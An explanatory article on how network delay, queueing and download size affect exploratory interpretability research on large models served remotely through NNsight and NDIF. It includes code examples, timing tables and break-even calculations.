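# Round-trip delay and the pace of exploratory interpretability research on remotely hosted models

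## How interpretability researchers work, and where the model runs

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network arrives at its output. A language model turns a prompt into a prediction by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which computes thousands of numbers that the next takes as input. Researchers read these numbers, called activations, and alter them to see how the prediction changes. They usually work in a notebook, a document in which blocks of code run one at a time and show their results underneath.

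Interpretability researchers need a running copy of the model whose internals they can access. A small model can run on one GPU (the kind of processor that runs neural networks). The largest models whose weights, or learned parameters, anyone may download need around a terabyte of GPU memory, and few academic groups have that much. Some researchers therefore send their experiments over the network to a hosted service, which keeps a large model loaded and runs other people's code on it. Every experiment then involves a round-trip delay, the time between submitting it and having the result in the notebook. How much that delay slows research depends on how often researchers have to wait for results, which depends on how they work.

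### Activations and activation patching

Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, completes the prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". An interpretability researcher would like to know where in its computation the model connects the museum's name with the city.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a small experiment that answers part of the question. NNsight is a programming library for reading and changing activations, and NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is its companion hosted service. The researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and on "The Colosseum is located in the city of". A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a separate set of activations for every token. The researchers copy the activations for the last token of "Colosseum", taken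 from the output of the sixth of the model's 32 layers, over those for the last token of "Louvre" at the same layer. The remaining layers then run on the altered values, and the model completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome".

Researchers call this activation patching. They copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another to find which parts of the model carry a piece of information. The result suggests that by the sixth layer, the activations at the end of the landmark's name already contain what the model needs to name the city. They might only identify the landmark as the Colosseum, with a later layer connecting it to Rome, or they might already encode Rome.

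An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during a run, and patching is one kind. A cruder kind sets some activations to a fixed number. In another example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, setting three neurons to a high value on the prompt "The truth is the" makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

### One turn of the loop

The Rome result suggests further experiments. The researcher might test whether the swap still works at the twentieth layer, whether it works at the last word of the prompt instead of the landmark's name, and what happens if both prompts ask for the country. Each test requires changing only a few lines of code. An iteration is one cycle of forming a hypothesis, writing the code, running it, reading the result and deciding what to try next.

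A researcher can plan some of this in advance. The prompt is about a dozen tokens long and the model has 32 layers, which gives nearly four hundred places to patch, and one job can try them all and map the results. The researcher can't plan the next experiment until the map is ready, because it depends on which places turned out to matter. Ten independent experiments can run in one job, but if each depends on the result before it, they take ten iterations, with a wait in each.

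*NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a forum post by the lead of the NNsight team, reproduces an exploratory experiment that a researcher had sent in a couple of days earlier. The researcher suspected that a handful of neurons in Llama 2 7B had a special role. The post's text gives their number as eight, but the code lists ten, spread over five layers. The code feeds the model three short prompts, "Q: cheap", "Q: big" and "Q: fast", each of them twice, forces the neurons on in the second copy only, and prints the most likely answers side by side. It fits on one screen, and its only purpose is to help the researcher decide whether the hunch is worth another hour of work.

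Running the model can take up very little of such an iteration. NDIF's *The Fabric* mentions tasks that run for a fraction of a second. When the model is already in memory, the researcher spends nearly all of the iteration thinking and typing, and a one-minute wait for a remote machine could easily become the longest single step.

### Four ways to reach a large model

The simplest arrangement is to run the model on a machine the researcher owns. The researcher waits once for the weights to load into GPU memory, and after that only for the computation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the limit on model size at about 70 billion parameters for labs with high-end 80-gigabyte GPUs. A model of 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at the usual 16-bit precision, so it has to run across several machines, and the researcher must adapt the experiment's code to this.

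On university computing clusters, researchers reserve whole machines for a fixed period. For each reservation, they wait for the scheduler to grant a node and then for the weights to load. Once the model has loaded, a reserved node behaves much like an owned one, and both count as direct access. Anthropic's internal system Garçon is similar in that each user allocates a separate copy of the model on a remote cluster.

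A hosted service keeps one copy of the model loaded for many users, so they don't have to wait for it to load. But every experiment is delayed while the request travels to the server, waits in a queue behind other people's requests (the queue wait), and runs, and while the results travel back. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NDIF serves its users one after another on the same copy of the model, and merging several users' requests into one run was still only planned.

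The remaining route is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected environment in which code can use weights that the researcher cannot see or copy. It suits companies that will not publish their weights. The wait depends on the owner's rules. The loop may be nearly as quick as on the researcher's own machine if the whole notebook runs inside the enclave, but it may be very slow if someone has to approve each script or result.

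Hosted services can also pursue this protection by limiting downloads. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), a memo by NDIF's director, proposes capping the data that leaves the service, so that stealing a very large model would take the combined bandwidth of all users for many months. Bau expects legitimate work to need few downloads, but the cap would add delay for researchers who like to download activations and inspect them locally. It remains a proposal for closed models, and all the models NDIF hosts have published weights.

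### Deferred execution

Interpretability code ordinarily runs in the same place as the model, so it can read an activation as soon as a layer produces it. When a network separates the two, this becomes slower, because every read or change in the middle of a run sends activations to the researcher's machine and back. Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers, handles interventions this way.

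NNsight moves the code to the model instead. The researcher writes the experiment as one block, and the library records the block first and runs it later as a whole. This is deferred execution, and the block is a trace. Here is the Louvre experiment as a trace, in the syntax that PyPI's *nnsight* page documents for version 0.8.4 of November 2026 (PyPI is the public index of Python packages):

```python
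from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
prompts = ["The Colosseum is located in the city of",
           "The Louvre is located in the city of"]

with model.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    hidden = model.model.layers[5].output
    hidden[1, -7] = hidden[0, -7]
    scores = model.output.logits[1, -1].save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(scores.argmax()))
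```

The `with` line opens the trace, and the three indented lines are the experiment. They take the output of the sixth layer (Python counts from zero), copy one set of activations from the Colosseum prompt to the Louvre prompt, and pick out the model's scores for the next word. The index is -7 because both prompts end in the same six words, which puts the last token of the landmark's name seventh from the end. `.save()` marks a value the researcher wants back, and anything unsaved, such as `hidden`, is gone when the block ends. `remote=True` sends the block to NDIF, which requires an access key. Without that argument, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine. The last line is ordinary Python that runs in the notebook.

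No value reaches the notebook until the whole block has run. A researcher who wants to look at `hidden` before deciding what to do with it has to save it, end the trace, inspect it, and send another trace.

Newer versions of the library ease this a little. The 2024 design turned each operation into a node of a graph and sent the graph to the server. According to NNsight's guide, the library now runs the researcher's code unchanged in a thread beside the model, and the thread pauses whenever the code needs an activation that the model has not yet computed. The code must therefore access layers in the order in which the model runs them; a request for layer 2 after layer 5 fails or hangs. Because the code runs alongside the model, ordinary `if` statements work on real values, so a researcher can write a decision into the trace in advance ("if this activation is large, zero that one"). NDIF announced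 the prerelease of this redesign, version 0.5, in June 2025.

Researchers can also bundle several traces into a session, which goes to the server as one request. Later traces in a session can use values from earlier ones without first returning them to the notebook. This helps with jobs like training a small add-on to the model, where hundreds of runs follow a fixed recipe. Traces and sessions save round trips only for steps the researcher planned in advance. In exploratory work, the important step is often one that nobody foresaw, and it requires a new request.

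### Why anyone accepts the wait

Many researchers can avoid the wait by using a smaller model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to count how many had done so. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability research and excluded surveys, tutorials, papers from before 2019, and papers without experiments on open-weight transformers, the type of network behind current language models. That left 184 papers. For each, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects on which random guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available by then. The size gap also grew, with the typical newly released open model 2.7 times as large as the typical studied one in 2019–2020 and 10.3 times as large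 in 2024.

These findings cover the field up to 2024 and have limitations. The sample comes from one survey's bibliography. Some models, mostly older ones, had no MMLU score, so the team used scores from models of similar size. People also choose small models for reasons other than hardware, since they are cheap to run and there is earlier work on the same model to build on. The count therefore shows a gap but not how much of it better access would close, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write only that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the cause. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract from the NDIF team at Northeastern University, still relies on the same 184 papers to derive a 40% gap on MMLU between commonly analysed models and the frontier.

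A well-equipped lab can run capable models such as Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B itself, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point to two studies that used them. In practice, such a lab chooses between a model of about 70 billion parameters that responds at once and one of 405 billion that responds after a round trip. Groups without that hardware have fewer options. Bau judged in 2024 that research on models above about 100 billion parameters was out of reach for most academics.

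### What NDIF offers

NDIF is a project of Northeastern University in Boston. The US National Science Foundation funds it, and it is free to use. Its computing capacity comes from Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois. *Cracking open AI's black box*, a June 2026 copy of NDIF's home page, lists one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four older A40s each, 32 GPUs in all.

The June copy marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm", without defining the labels. Presumably a hot model is already in GPU memory and a warm one has to load first. That would fit the memory limits, since at 16-bit precision the 405B model needs about 810 gigabytes, most of the combined memory of eight H200s, so that node could hardly hold both warm models at once. If so, a user who asks for a warm model has to wait for it to load, a delay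 that hosting otherwise removes.

Besides these four, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, a test version of its home page from April 2026, shows gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. The page also offers on-demand deployment, including of checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training. NDIF recruited users for a pilot of on-demand deployment in September 2025.

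The rules on who may use the service are not quite consistent. NDIF's *Get Started* offers a free access key and calls all the models "open for public use", while *The Fabric* reserves the government-funded hardware for educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A researcher abroad with no US collaborator is safer assuming the narrower rule applies. Some models also need their provider's permission, which users get through Hugging Face, the main public repository of models. Anyone can run the NNsight library on their own hardware.

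Users can reach the models in three ways. NNsight is for people who write their own traces. NNterp is built on NNsight and standardises common techniques, so that the same analysis runs on models with different internals. Workbench, in public beta since October 2025, runs in a browser and needs no code.

NDIF recommends developing a method on a small model locally and then running the same code on a large one remotely. This lets researchers make their early mistakes without round-trip delays, which they face only once their questions concern the large model itself.

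## What a remote request spends its time on: a calculation

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured that patching activations in Llama 3.1 8B for a batch of 32 prompts takes about a third of a second on a single machine with H100 GPUs. A researcher who sends the same experiment to a hosted service also waits for every step before and after that run. Most of these steps are short, but the queue wait and the download can take minutes. The researcher has a good deal of control over the download.

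### The path of a request

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a request's path through NDIF as designed in 2024. When the trace ends, NNsight serialises the experiment, turning the code into a string of bytes, and uploads it to NDIF's frontend, the server that faces the internet. A router passes the request to the machines that hold the model. NDIF splits a large model's weights into shards. The first shard receives the request and forwards it to the others, and each shard runs the whole experiment on its own slice of the weights.

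After the run, the first shard gathers the values the researcher marked with `.save()` and writes them to an object store, a file store on the frontend. It then sends a short notice to the researcher's machine over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open while the job runs. When the notice arrives, NNsight downloads the result, and the saved values appear in the notebook under the names the researcher gave them.

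The round trip T is the sum of these steps:

T = t_serialise + t_upload + W + S + t_store + t_notify + t_download

W is the queue wait and S the time the experiment spends running on the model.

| Term | What happens | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| t_serialise | NNsight turns the code into bytes | Data from the notebook that the code uses |
| t_upload | The bytes travel to the frontend | The same data, and a slow connection |
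| W | The request waits its turn | Other people's requests |
| S | The model runs with the researcher's code | Model size, number and length of prompts, the researcher's own computation |
| t_store | The first shard gathers and stores the saved values | Size of the saved values |
| t_notify | One short message travels back | Almost nothing |
| t_download | The saved values travel to the notebook | Size of the saved values, and a slow connection |

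A larger model takes longer to run, but its size affects the other terms only if the researcher sends or saves activations, which grow with the model. This fits the roughly constant remote overhead that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found in models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

The upload is normally tiny, since the code of an experiment like the Louvre one is under a kilobyte of text, but it can be much larger when the code refers to something large in the notebook. Suppose a researcher has trained a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that splits activations into more interpretable features, with 65,536 features for a model that computes 8,192 values per token. Its two weight matrices take up about 2.1 GB at 16-bit precision. Uploading them at 60 MB/s takes 36 seconds, and the researcher has to upload them again with each request unless the server keeps a copy.

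### What has changed since 2024

The steps are still the same, but the software has changed. Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) modified the NNsight library for version 0.5.16 so that it sends the experiment as Python source code. The 2024 design sent a graph of operations, and the releases just before 0.5.16 sent compiled Python code, which requires the notebook and the server to run matching Python versions. Sending source code removes a cause of failed requests but saves hardly any time, because the code was already small.

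The same release compresses requests and results with zstandard, a newer method. This probably helps little with activations, since long lists of floating-point numbers tend to compress poorly. The release also caches model identifiers, so the library doesn't have to look up the model on Hugging Face before every request.

Two other changes affect the wait more. Researchers can submit a request without blocking the notebook and collect the result later. This doesn't shorten the round trip, but they can write the next experiment in the meantime or have several independent requests under way. The server can also call a function on the researcher's machine in the middle of the job and get the values back. This allows experiments that need something only the researcher has, but it adds a network exchange to S. If the model sits idle during that exchange, everyone in the queue waits too.

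Since January 2026 the library has displayed the progress of each request. According to the NNsight release notes (2026), the display gives the time elapsed in each phase, with labels such as "queued", "running" and "completed". A researcher can therefore see W and S separately and tell whether the queue or the experiment made a request slow.

NDIF's published server software now starts four programs: Redis, a fast in-memory database; RustFS, an object store; Ray, which distributes work over machines; and the service that receives requests. They divide the work much as in the 2024 design. NNsight has since reached version 0.8.4, and details of the request path may have changed again.

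### The size of a download

Take a model with 80 layers that computes 8,192 values per token position in each layer, at 2 bytes per value. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models NDIF keeps loaded, has these dimensions. The outputs of all layers at one token position then take up

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB.

A batch of 32 prompts with 128 tokens each has 4,096 token positions, and its activations total about 5.4 GB. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran one of their tests on a network of about 60 MB/s, which would download the activations in 89 seconds. A home connection of 100 megabits per second (12.5 MB/s) would take about seven minutes.

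| What the researcher saves | Size | Download at 60 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of all layers, all tokens | 5.4 GB | 89 s |
| Scores for every possible next token, at all tokens | 1.05 GB | 18 s |
| Outputs of all layers, last token only | 42 MB | 0.7 s |
| One score per layer and prompt | 10 KB | Under 1 ms |

The second row assumes Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Saving the whole output is an easy mistake to make, because it is the usual way to get a model's answer, and the quick-start example on the library's PyPI page does it. When the model runs on the researcher's own machine, this adds no download time, since the values are already there.

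Attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, can be worse because their size grows with the square of the prompt length. With 64 sets of them per layer, as in Llama 3.1 70B, they add another 5.4 GB for this batch, and about 21 GB if the prompts are twice as long. The library also has a one-line command that caches the outputs of all the model's modules, and downloading them all from a large model would take longer still. Participants in a European pilot of an NDIF-style service reported downloads of up to half an hour, which would be 108 GB at 60 MB/s.

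Researchers can calculate the size of an activation before they send a request. The library's `scan` command reports the activation's shape without running the full model, and multiplying the dimensions together and then by the bytes per value gives the size.

### Computing the summary next to the model

The last row of the table is over 500,000 times smaller than the first. A researcher gets from one to the other by server-side reduction, which means computing the summary in the trace, next to the model, and saving only the summary. The following trace does this for 32 prompts that should all continue with "Paris":

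```python
answer = model.tokenizer.encode(" Paris", add_special_tokens=False)[0]

with model.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    scores = list().save()
    for layer in model.model.layers:
        hidden = layer.output[:, -1]
        guesses = model.lm_head(model.model.norm(hidden))
        scores.append(guesses[:, answer].float())
```

For each layer, the code passes the activations at the last token through the model's two final steps (`norm` and `lm_head`), which turn them into scores for the next token, and keeps only the score for "Paris". This technique, called the logit lens, shows at which layer the model starts to favour the right answer. The result is 80 × 32 scores at 4 bytes each, or about 10 KB.

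The reduction also helps with interventions. On Petals, the volunteer network, every patch sends a layer's activations to the researcher and back. For the batch above, one layer's output is 67 MB, which takes 1.1 seconds each way at 60 MB/s. Patching each of the 80 layers in turn would take about three minutes for transfers alone. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' comparison of Petals and NDIF on patching, NDIF could compute a measure such as the difference between the model's scores for two candidate words on the server and return only that.

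A researcher who saves only a summary needs another request to answer a different question about the same run, for example to see the activations behind odd-looking scores. In exploratory work it can therefore be quicker to save somewhat more than the question needs. The last-token activations take 0.7 seconds to download. If another round trip would take 5 seconds, saving them is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing them is above 0.7/5, or 14%. Saving all 5.4 GB is almost never worthwhile by this test.

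### Sending several steps at once

The overhead, h, is everything in T except the run time S, so T = h + S. Sending n traces one by one takes n(h + S). Sending them in one session takes h + nS, a saving of (n − 1)h, because the traces share one upload, one queue wait and one download. With an overhead of 2 seconds, 200 training steps of half a second each take 500 seconds as separate requests and 102 seconds as a session.

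Using one trace's activations in another also saves time, because the researcher doesn't have to download them and upload them again. Doing so for all the activations in the batch above would take three minutes at 60 MB/s.

Sessions suit experiments in which a rule can determine the next step, for instance "find the five layers with the highest scores, then patch only those". Participants in the European pilot described in *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) asked for a way to chain steps within a single task, such as selecting the top results and then probing them.

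### Waiting behind other people

The queue wait is the one term that depends on strangers. Queueing theory has a formula for its average, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

Here λ (lambda) is the average number of requests that arrive per second. S is the run time of a request, which varies, and E[S] is its mean. E[S²] is the mean of the squared run times. ρ (rho) equals λE[S] and is the fraction of time the model is busy. W is the mean wait before a request starts to run.

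The formula assumes that one copy of the model handles requests one at a time, in the order they arrive, and that requests arrive at random and independently of each other. These assumptions are a reasonable first description of NDIF's 2024 design and of the European pilot, whose server also took requests in order.

The formula follows from adding up what a new request has to wait for. On average, λW requests are ahead of it and each takes E[S] to run, for a total of ρW. A run may also be in progress. A request that arrives at random is more likely to land in a long run than a short one, in proportion to the run's length, and on average half of that run remains. This adds λE[S²]/2, so W = ρW + λE[S²]/2, and solving for W gives the formula.

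Suppose one request arrives per minute, so λ = 1/60, and the mean run time is 7.9 seconds. The model is then busy 13% of the time. If every request takes exactly 7.9 seconds, E[S²] is 62.4 and the mean wait is

W = (62.4 / 60) / (2 × 0.868) ≈ 0.6 seconds.

Now suppose that 95% of the requests take 2 seconds and 5% take 120 seconds, perhaps because a few users send long training sessions. The mean run time is still 7.9 seconds, but E[S²] rises to 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 14,400 = 723.8. The mean wait becomes about 7 seconds, nearly twelve times as long, although the service does the same amount of work.

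Most requests don't wait at all, so the average wait is a poor guide to what researchers would notice. In both cases the model is free for 87% of requests. The other 13% wait about 4.5 seconds on average when all runs are equally long, and about 53 seconds when a few are much longer. A researcher on the second service would usually notice no wait, but about one request in eight would take long enough for them to start doing something else.

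At this load, letting short requests go ahead of long ones reduces the mean wait for a two-second request only from 6.9 to 6.2 seconds, because most of the wait comes from the run already in progress. Splitting long jobs into two-second pieces and letting short requests in between them would reduce the mean wait to about 0.14 seconds. If the server runs a session from start to finish, the researcher who sends it saves many round trips, but everyone else waits longer because they queue behind one long run.

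A small service could plausibly receive one request a minute. The European pilot had 16 researchers and received over 700 requests on its busiest day, about one a minute over twelve hours, though they were spread over several models. Waits rise steeply as a model becomes more popular. At five requests a minute with the same mix of short and long runs, the model is busy 66% of the time and the mean wait is 88 seconds. If all runs were the same length, the mean wait would still be 7.6 seconds.

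Real requests don't arrive as the formula assumes. A researcher in a notebook usually waits for one result before sending the next request, so a small group of users sends requests more slowly as the queue grows, and the formula overstates the wait. It understates the wait when scripts send dozens of requests at once. A service can also load a second copy of a popular model, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that NDIF can do this.

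### When loading the model once is quicker

With direct access the researcher pays the loading time once, and with a hosted service the overhead h on each iteration.

Let L be the loading time, n the number of iterations in a sitting, and c the time the researcher spends thinking and typing in each one. Direct access takes L + n(c + S), and the hosted service takes n(c + S + h). If the runs themselves are equally fast in both places, the two are equal when

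n = L / h.

With fewer iterations than this the hosted service is quicker, and with more the researcher's own machine is.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured 6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B with NNsight and 21 seconds with TransformerLens, another interpretability library. TransformerLens is probably slower because it converts the weights to a standard format. They also found that loading time grows nearly in proportion to model size. At the NNsight rate, a 70B model would take about 53 seconds to load and a 405B model about 5 minutes. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the machine reads the larger models' weights just as fast, and a cluster's shared disks may be much slower.

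The table shows the break-even number of iterations for three overheads. I assume 1 second for a request with a small result and no queue, then add the mean waits for the mixed workload above.

| Model | No queue (h = 1 s) | One request a minute (h = 8 s) | Five requests a minute (h = 89 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B (loads in 6 s) | 6 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| 70B (53 s) | 53 | 7 | Under 1 |
| 405B (5 min) | 300 | 38 | 3 |

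The comparison shifts further towards the hosted service if the researcher has to wait for a cluster to grant a machine. At an overhead of 8 seconds, a half-hour wait adds 225 iterations to the break-even point. The researcher also has to spend L again whenever the notebook crashes or the reservation runs out, so n counts iterations per load.

How much the overhead slows research depends mostly on c. In a three-hour session with the 70B model and an overhead of 8 seconds, a researcher who spends five minutes on each iteration completes about 35 iterations remotely and 36 directly, a difference of 2%. A researcher who makes quick changes, such as trying another layer or prompt every 30 seconds, completes 284 remotely, about a fifth fewer than the 358 possible directly.

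## Timed comparisons of remote and direct execution

The break-even calculation assumed that a hosted service adds one second to every request. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran one patching experiment on a cluster node and then through the hosted service NDIF, and the remote runs took 0.3 to 0.9 seconds longer. A researcher who spends even half a minute thinking and typing in each iteration would hardly notice the difference, so if hosted services slow people down, most of the delay probably comes from something these tests left out. The team also concluded that remote runs are faster for all but small models, but their figures support this only for one way of working.

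### Four libraries on one machine

NNsight records code and runs it later, which might make it slower than other libraries even on the researcher's own machine. To test this, the team first compared it with three libraries that run locally: baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens. They used one cluster node with four H100 GPUs. The task was to patch activations for 32 prompts from a standard dataset of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model completes with "Mary".

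| Library | Load Llama 3.1 8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Gemma 7B | Patch Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 s | 0.073 s | 0.220 s | 0.352 s |
| pyvene | 5.7 s | 0.074 s | 0.222 s | 0.348 s |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 s | 0.205 s | 0.208 s | 0.332 s |
| NNsight | 6.0 s | 0.073 s | 0.227 s | 0.335 s |

On Llama, the slowest library took 6% longer than the fastest, a difference of 20 milliseconds. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name TransformerLens's slow loading as the one exception to the libraries' similar performance. In their figures, TransformerLens also took almost three times as long as the others to patch GPT2-XL, the smallest model. Neither exception matters much to someone who loads a model once and then works with it for an afternoon. The team concludes that researchers with their own node should choose a library by its features and ease of use.

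This makes NNsight a fair baseline for the remote test. When the same NNsight code takes longer through NDIF than on the node, the difference comes from the service and the network.

### The same experiment through NDIF

For the remote test, the team used OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022 in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They repeated the test with two Llama models and took 128 samples of each measurement. The last column below is the remote patching time minus the patching time on the node.

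| Model | Setup, node | Setup, NDIF | Patching, node | Patching, NDIF | Extra time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 s | 0.15 s | 0.02 s | 0.54 s | 0.52 s |
| OPT 350M | 0.85 s | 0.30 s | 0.04 s | 0.59 s | 0.55 s |
| OPT 1.3B | 1.24 s | 0.41 s | 0.07 s | 0.63 s | 0.56 s |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 s | 0.36 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s | 0.37 s |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.47 s | 0.32 s | 0.26 s | 0.55 s | 0.29 s |
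| OPT 13B | 5.97 s | 0.37 s | 0.43 s | 0.77 s | 0.34 s |
| OPT 30B | 11.34 s | 0.34 s | 0.91 s | 1.30 s | 0.38 s |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 s | 0.42 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s | 0.85 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 s | 0.52 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | 0.67 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 s | 0.70 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s | 0.38 s |

Running a model directly on the node requires loading its weights first. With NDIF, the weights are already loaded, and NNsight only builds an empty copy of the model on the researcher's machine, with the layer shapes but no weight values. This takes about half a second regardless of the model's size.

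Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the extra time per run "roughly constant". It varies by a factor of three but doesn't grow steadily with model size. The 30B model has a smaller overhead than the 125M model, although its weights take up 240 times as much memory.

The 66B model's extra half second might come from splitting the model across GPUs. It is the only OPT model too large for a single H100, and NDIF has to gather a sharded activation into one piece before the researcher's code can use it. But Llama 3.1 70B doesn't fit on one GPU either, and its overhead is only 0.38 seconds. The remote times may just depend on the state of the network and the server at the time of the test. They also varied much more between repeats, by about 0.12 seconds for the smallest model, compared with 0.001 seconds on the node.

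For a small model, overhead accounts for most of the round trip. Patching OPT 125M took 26 times as long remotely as on the node. With Llama 3.1 70B, the remote run took 19% longer, a difference the researcher would have trouble noticing.

### Are remote runs faster above 3 billion parameters?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write in their main text that remote execution improves run times in their setting for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Judged by patching time alone, this is false at every size they tested. It is hard to see how it could be true, because both setups used the same type of GPU and the remote run did the same computation plus some communication.

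The claim that NDIF is faster than direct execution above 3 billion parameters makes sense only if loading counts as part of the run. With setup and patching combined, OPT 2.7B took 1.99 seconds on the node and 0.85 seconds through NDIF, and the gap widens quickly with model size. Even then, the threshold is below 3 billion. NDIF was already faster at 1.3 billion parameters (1.04 seconds against 1.31), and the two were level at 350 million.

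Whether loading time should count depends on how the researcher works. With Llama 3.1 70B, a script that loads the model for every experiment would take 46 seconds on the node and 3 seconds through NDIF. Exploratory work is usually done in a notebook that stays open on a reserved node, where the model loads only once and the node makes up the loading time after 114 runs.

The node also had fast storage. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 141 GB at 16-bit precision, so the node must have read the weights at more than 3 GB per second. At 500 MB per second, loading would take nearly five minutes.

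The test used equivalent GPUs for remote and direct execution, which isolates the delay added by the network but leaves out researchers who use a hosted service because they have no H100s. The team doesn't say how far the researcher's machine was from the server in this test. A user on another continent would wait longer, probably by a few tenths of a second per request.

### Why Petals loses on patching

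Petals also lets researchers share a large model, but their code runs on their own machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of Petals and NDIF on a server with one RTX A6000, an older workstation GPU, and connected to it over a network at about 60 MB per second. Heithoff's team later ran the European pilot on the same type of GPU.

The first test compared NDIF and Petals on ordinary inference, in which the researcher sends a prompt and gets back the model's final activations. The two systems took about the same time. NDIF could have returned just the predicted word, but in this test it returned the final activations, as Petals does, to keep the comparison fair.

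On activation patching NDIF was clearly faster. The team published the result only as a chart, but it is easy to see where the time goes. With Petals, the researcher's machine

1. sends the prompt's embeddings (the numbers that represent its tokens) to the server,
2. receives the activations at the layer of interest,
3. changes them and sends them back, and
4. receives the final activations, from which it computes the score.

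Each step transfers an array with one row of numbers per token. For 32 prompts of 16 tokens and a model with 4,096 values per token, the array is about 4.2 MB, which takes 0.07 seconds at 60 MB/s. Four transfers add 0.28 seconds. With 128-token prompts, the four transfers add 2.2 seconds. Each additional layer the researcher patches in the same run requires two more transfers.

NDIF had two advantages in the patching test. It avoided the exchange in the middle of the run, and it returned a summary, while Petals returned the final activations. If the test had instead saved the activations at every layer, as people often do when they don't yet know what they are looking for, NDIF would have had to send much more data than Petals did.

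A faster network would narrow the gap. The private copy also avoided the usual difficulty with Petals, whose volunteer network may spread one model over computers in several countries and pass activations between them during every run.

### Newer and faster engines

The remote timings date from 2024, before the NNsight team rebuilt the library and changed what it sends to the server. Later benchmarks cover local runs. *nnterp* (2025), which introduces the NNterp library, relies on the 2024 results and argues that NNterp should be about as fast as NNsight because it is a thin layer over it. The paper also says NNsight matches or beats TransformerLens while using less memory. But the 2024 tables contain only times, and TransformerLens was about 8% faster at patching Gemma 7B.

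*TDHook* (2025) presents a rival library and includes an independent timing of NNsight on interventions, run on a 40 GB slice of an A100 GPU. Its developers started a new process for each task, which suits a comparison of complete scripts. A notebook user starts the process only once, so the results need some care when applied to interactive work.

The largest timing differences come from changing the engine that runs the model. NNsight normally runs models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is flexible but slow at producing long answers. vLLM, an engine for serving models to many users, combines tokens from different requests into one pass through the model and refills the batch as answers finish. The vLLM-Lens plugin reads and changes activations while vLLM runs.

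vLLM-Lens's developers timed it on one GPU by having OPT-30B write 1,000 answers to prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions, and collecting the activations at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as plain Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's own vLLM mode and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. Collecting the activations made it about 20% slower than vLLM alone.

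The developers ran the test on the cluster where they had tuned their plugin, as they acknowledge, although they also searched for the largest batch size that each competing library could handle. They tested NNsight 0.6.3. In a provisional run with a fix that the NNsight team was preparing, NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. PyPI now lists NNsight 0.8.4, so the problem behind the factor of 10.6 has probably been fixed. The developers did not time NNsight's remote mode, so the test doesn't show how NDIF compares.

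The task also differs from patching because the model runs once for every new token when it writes 1,000 answers, so an engine that keeps its batches full saves a great deal of time. Patching 32 short prompts takes a single pass over a full batch, which leaves little for a better scheduler to improve. Researchers would benefit from the faster engine when they test a hypothesis on hundreds of generated answers, as they often do after patching produces an interesting result.

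Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, makes similar claims for interp-engine, which powers the interpretability website Neuronpedia and also runs on vLLM by default. Lin reports that on DeepSeek V4 Flash it finished one analysis about seven times as fast as Transformers, with the same outputs, and that its throughput, the work completed per second across all requests, was over 40 times as high. A researcher waiting for one result would notice the sevenfold speedup, while the higher throughput matters mainly to whoever runs the server.

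A faster engine helps the researcher indirectly, by shortening the queue. In the earlier example with five requests a minute, a few of them long, the mean wait was 88 seconds. If every run took a tenth as long, the same formula would give a mean wait of 0.3 seconds. The wait falls much more than tenfold because the model is busy far less often and the occasional long run ends sooner. Few workloads would speed up so evenly, but a faster engine could easily save users of a busy service more time than any improvement to the network.

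The newer tools also make direct access to very large models more practical for groups that have the hardware. The vLLM-Lens developers ran three lie-detection probes (small classifiers that read activations) over 371 samples. This took just under two minutes with Gemma 3 27B on two H100s, and four minutes and 26 seconds with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on 16 H100s.

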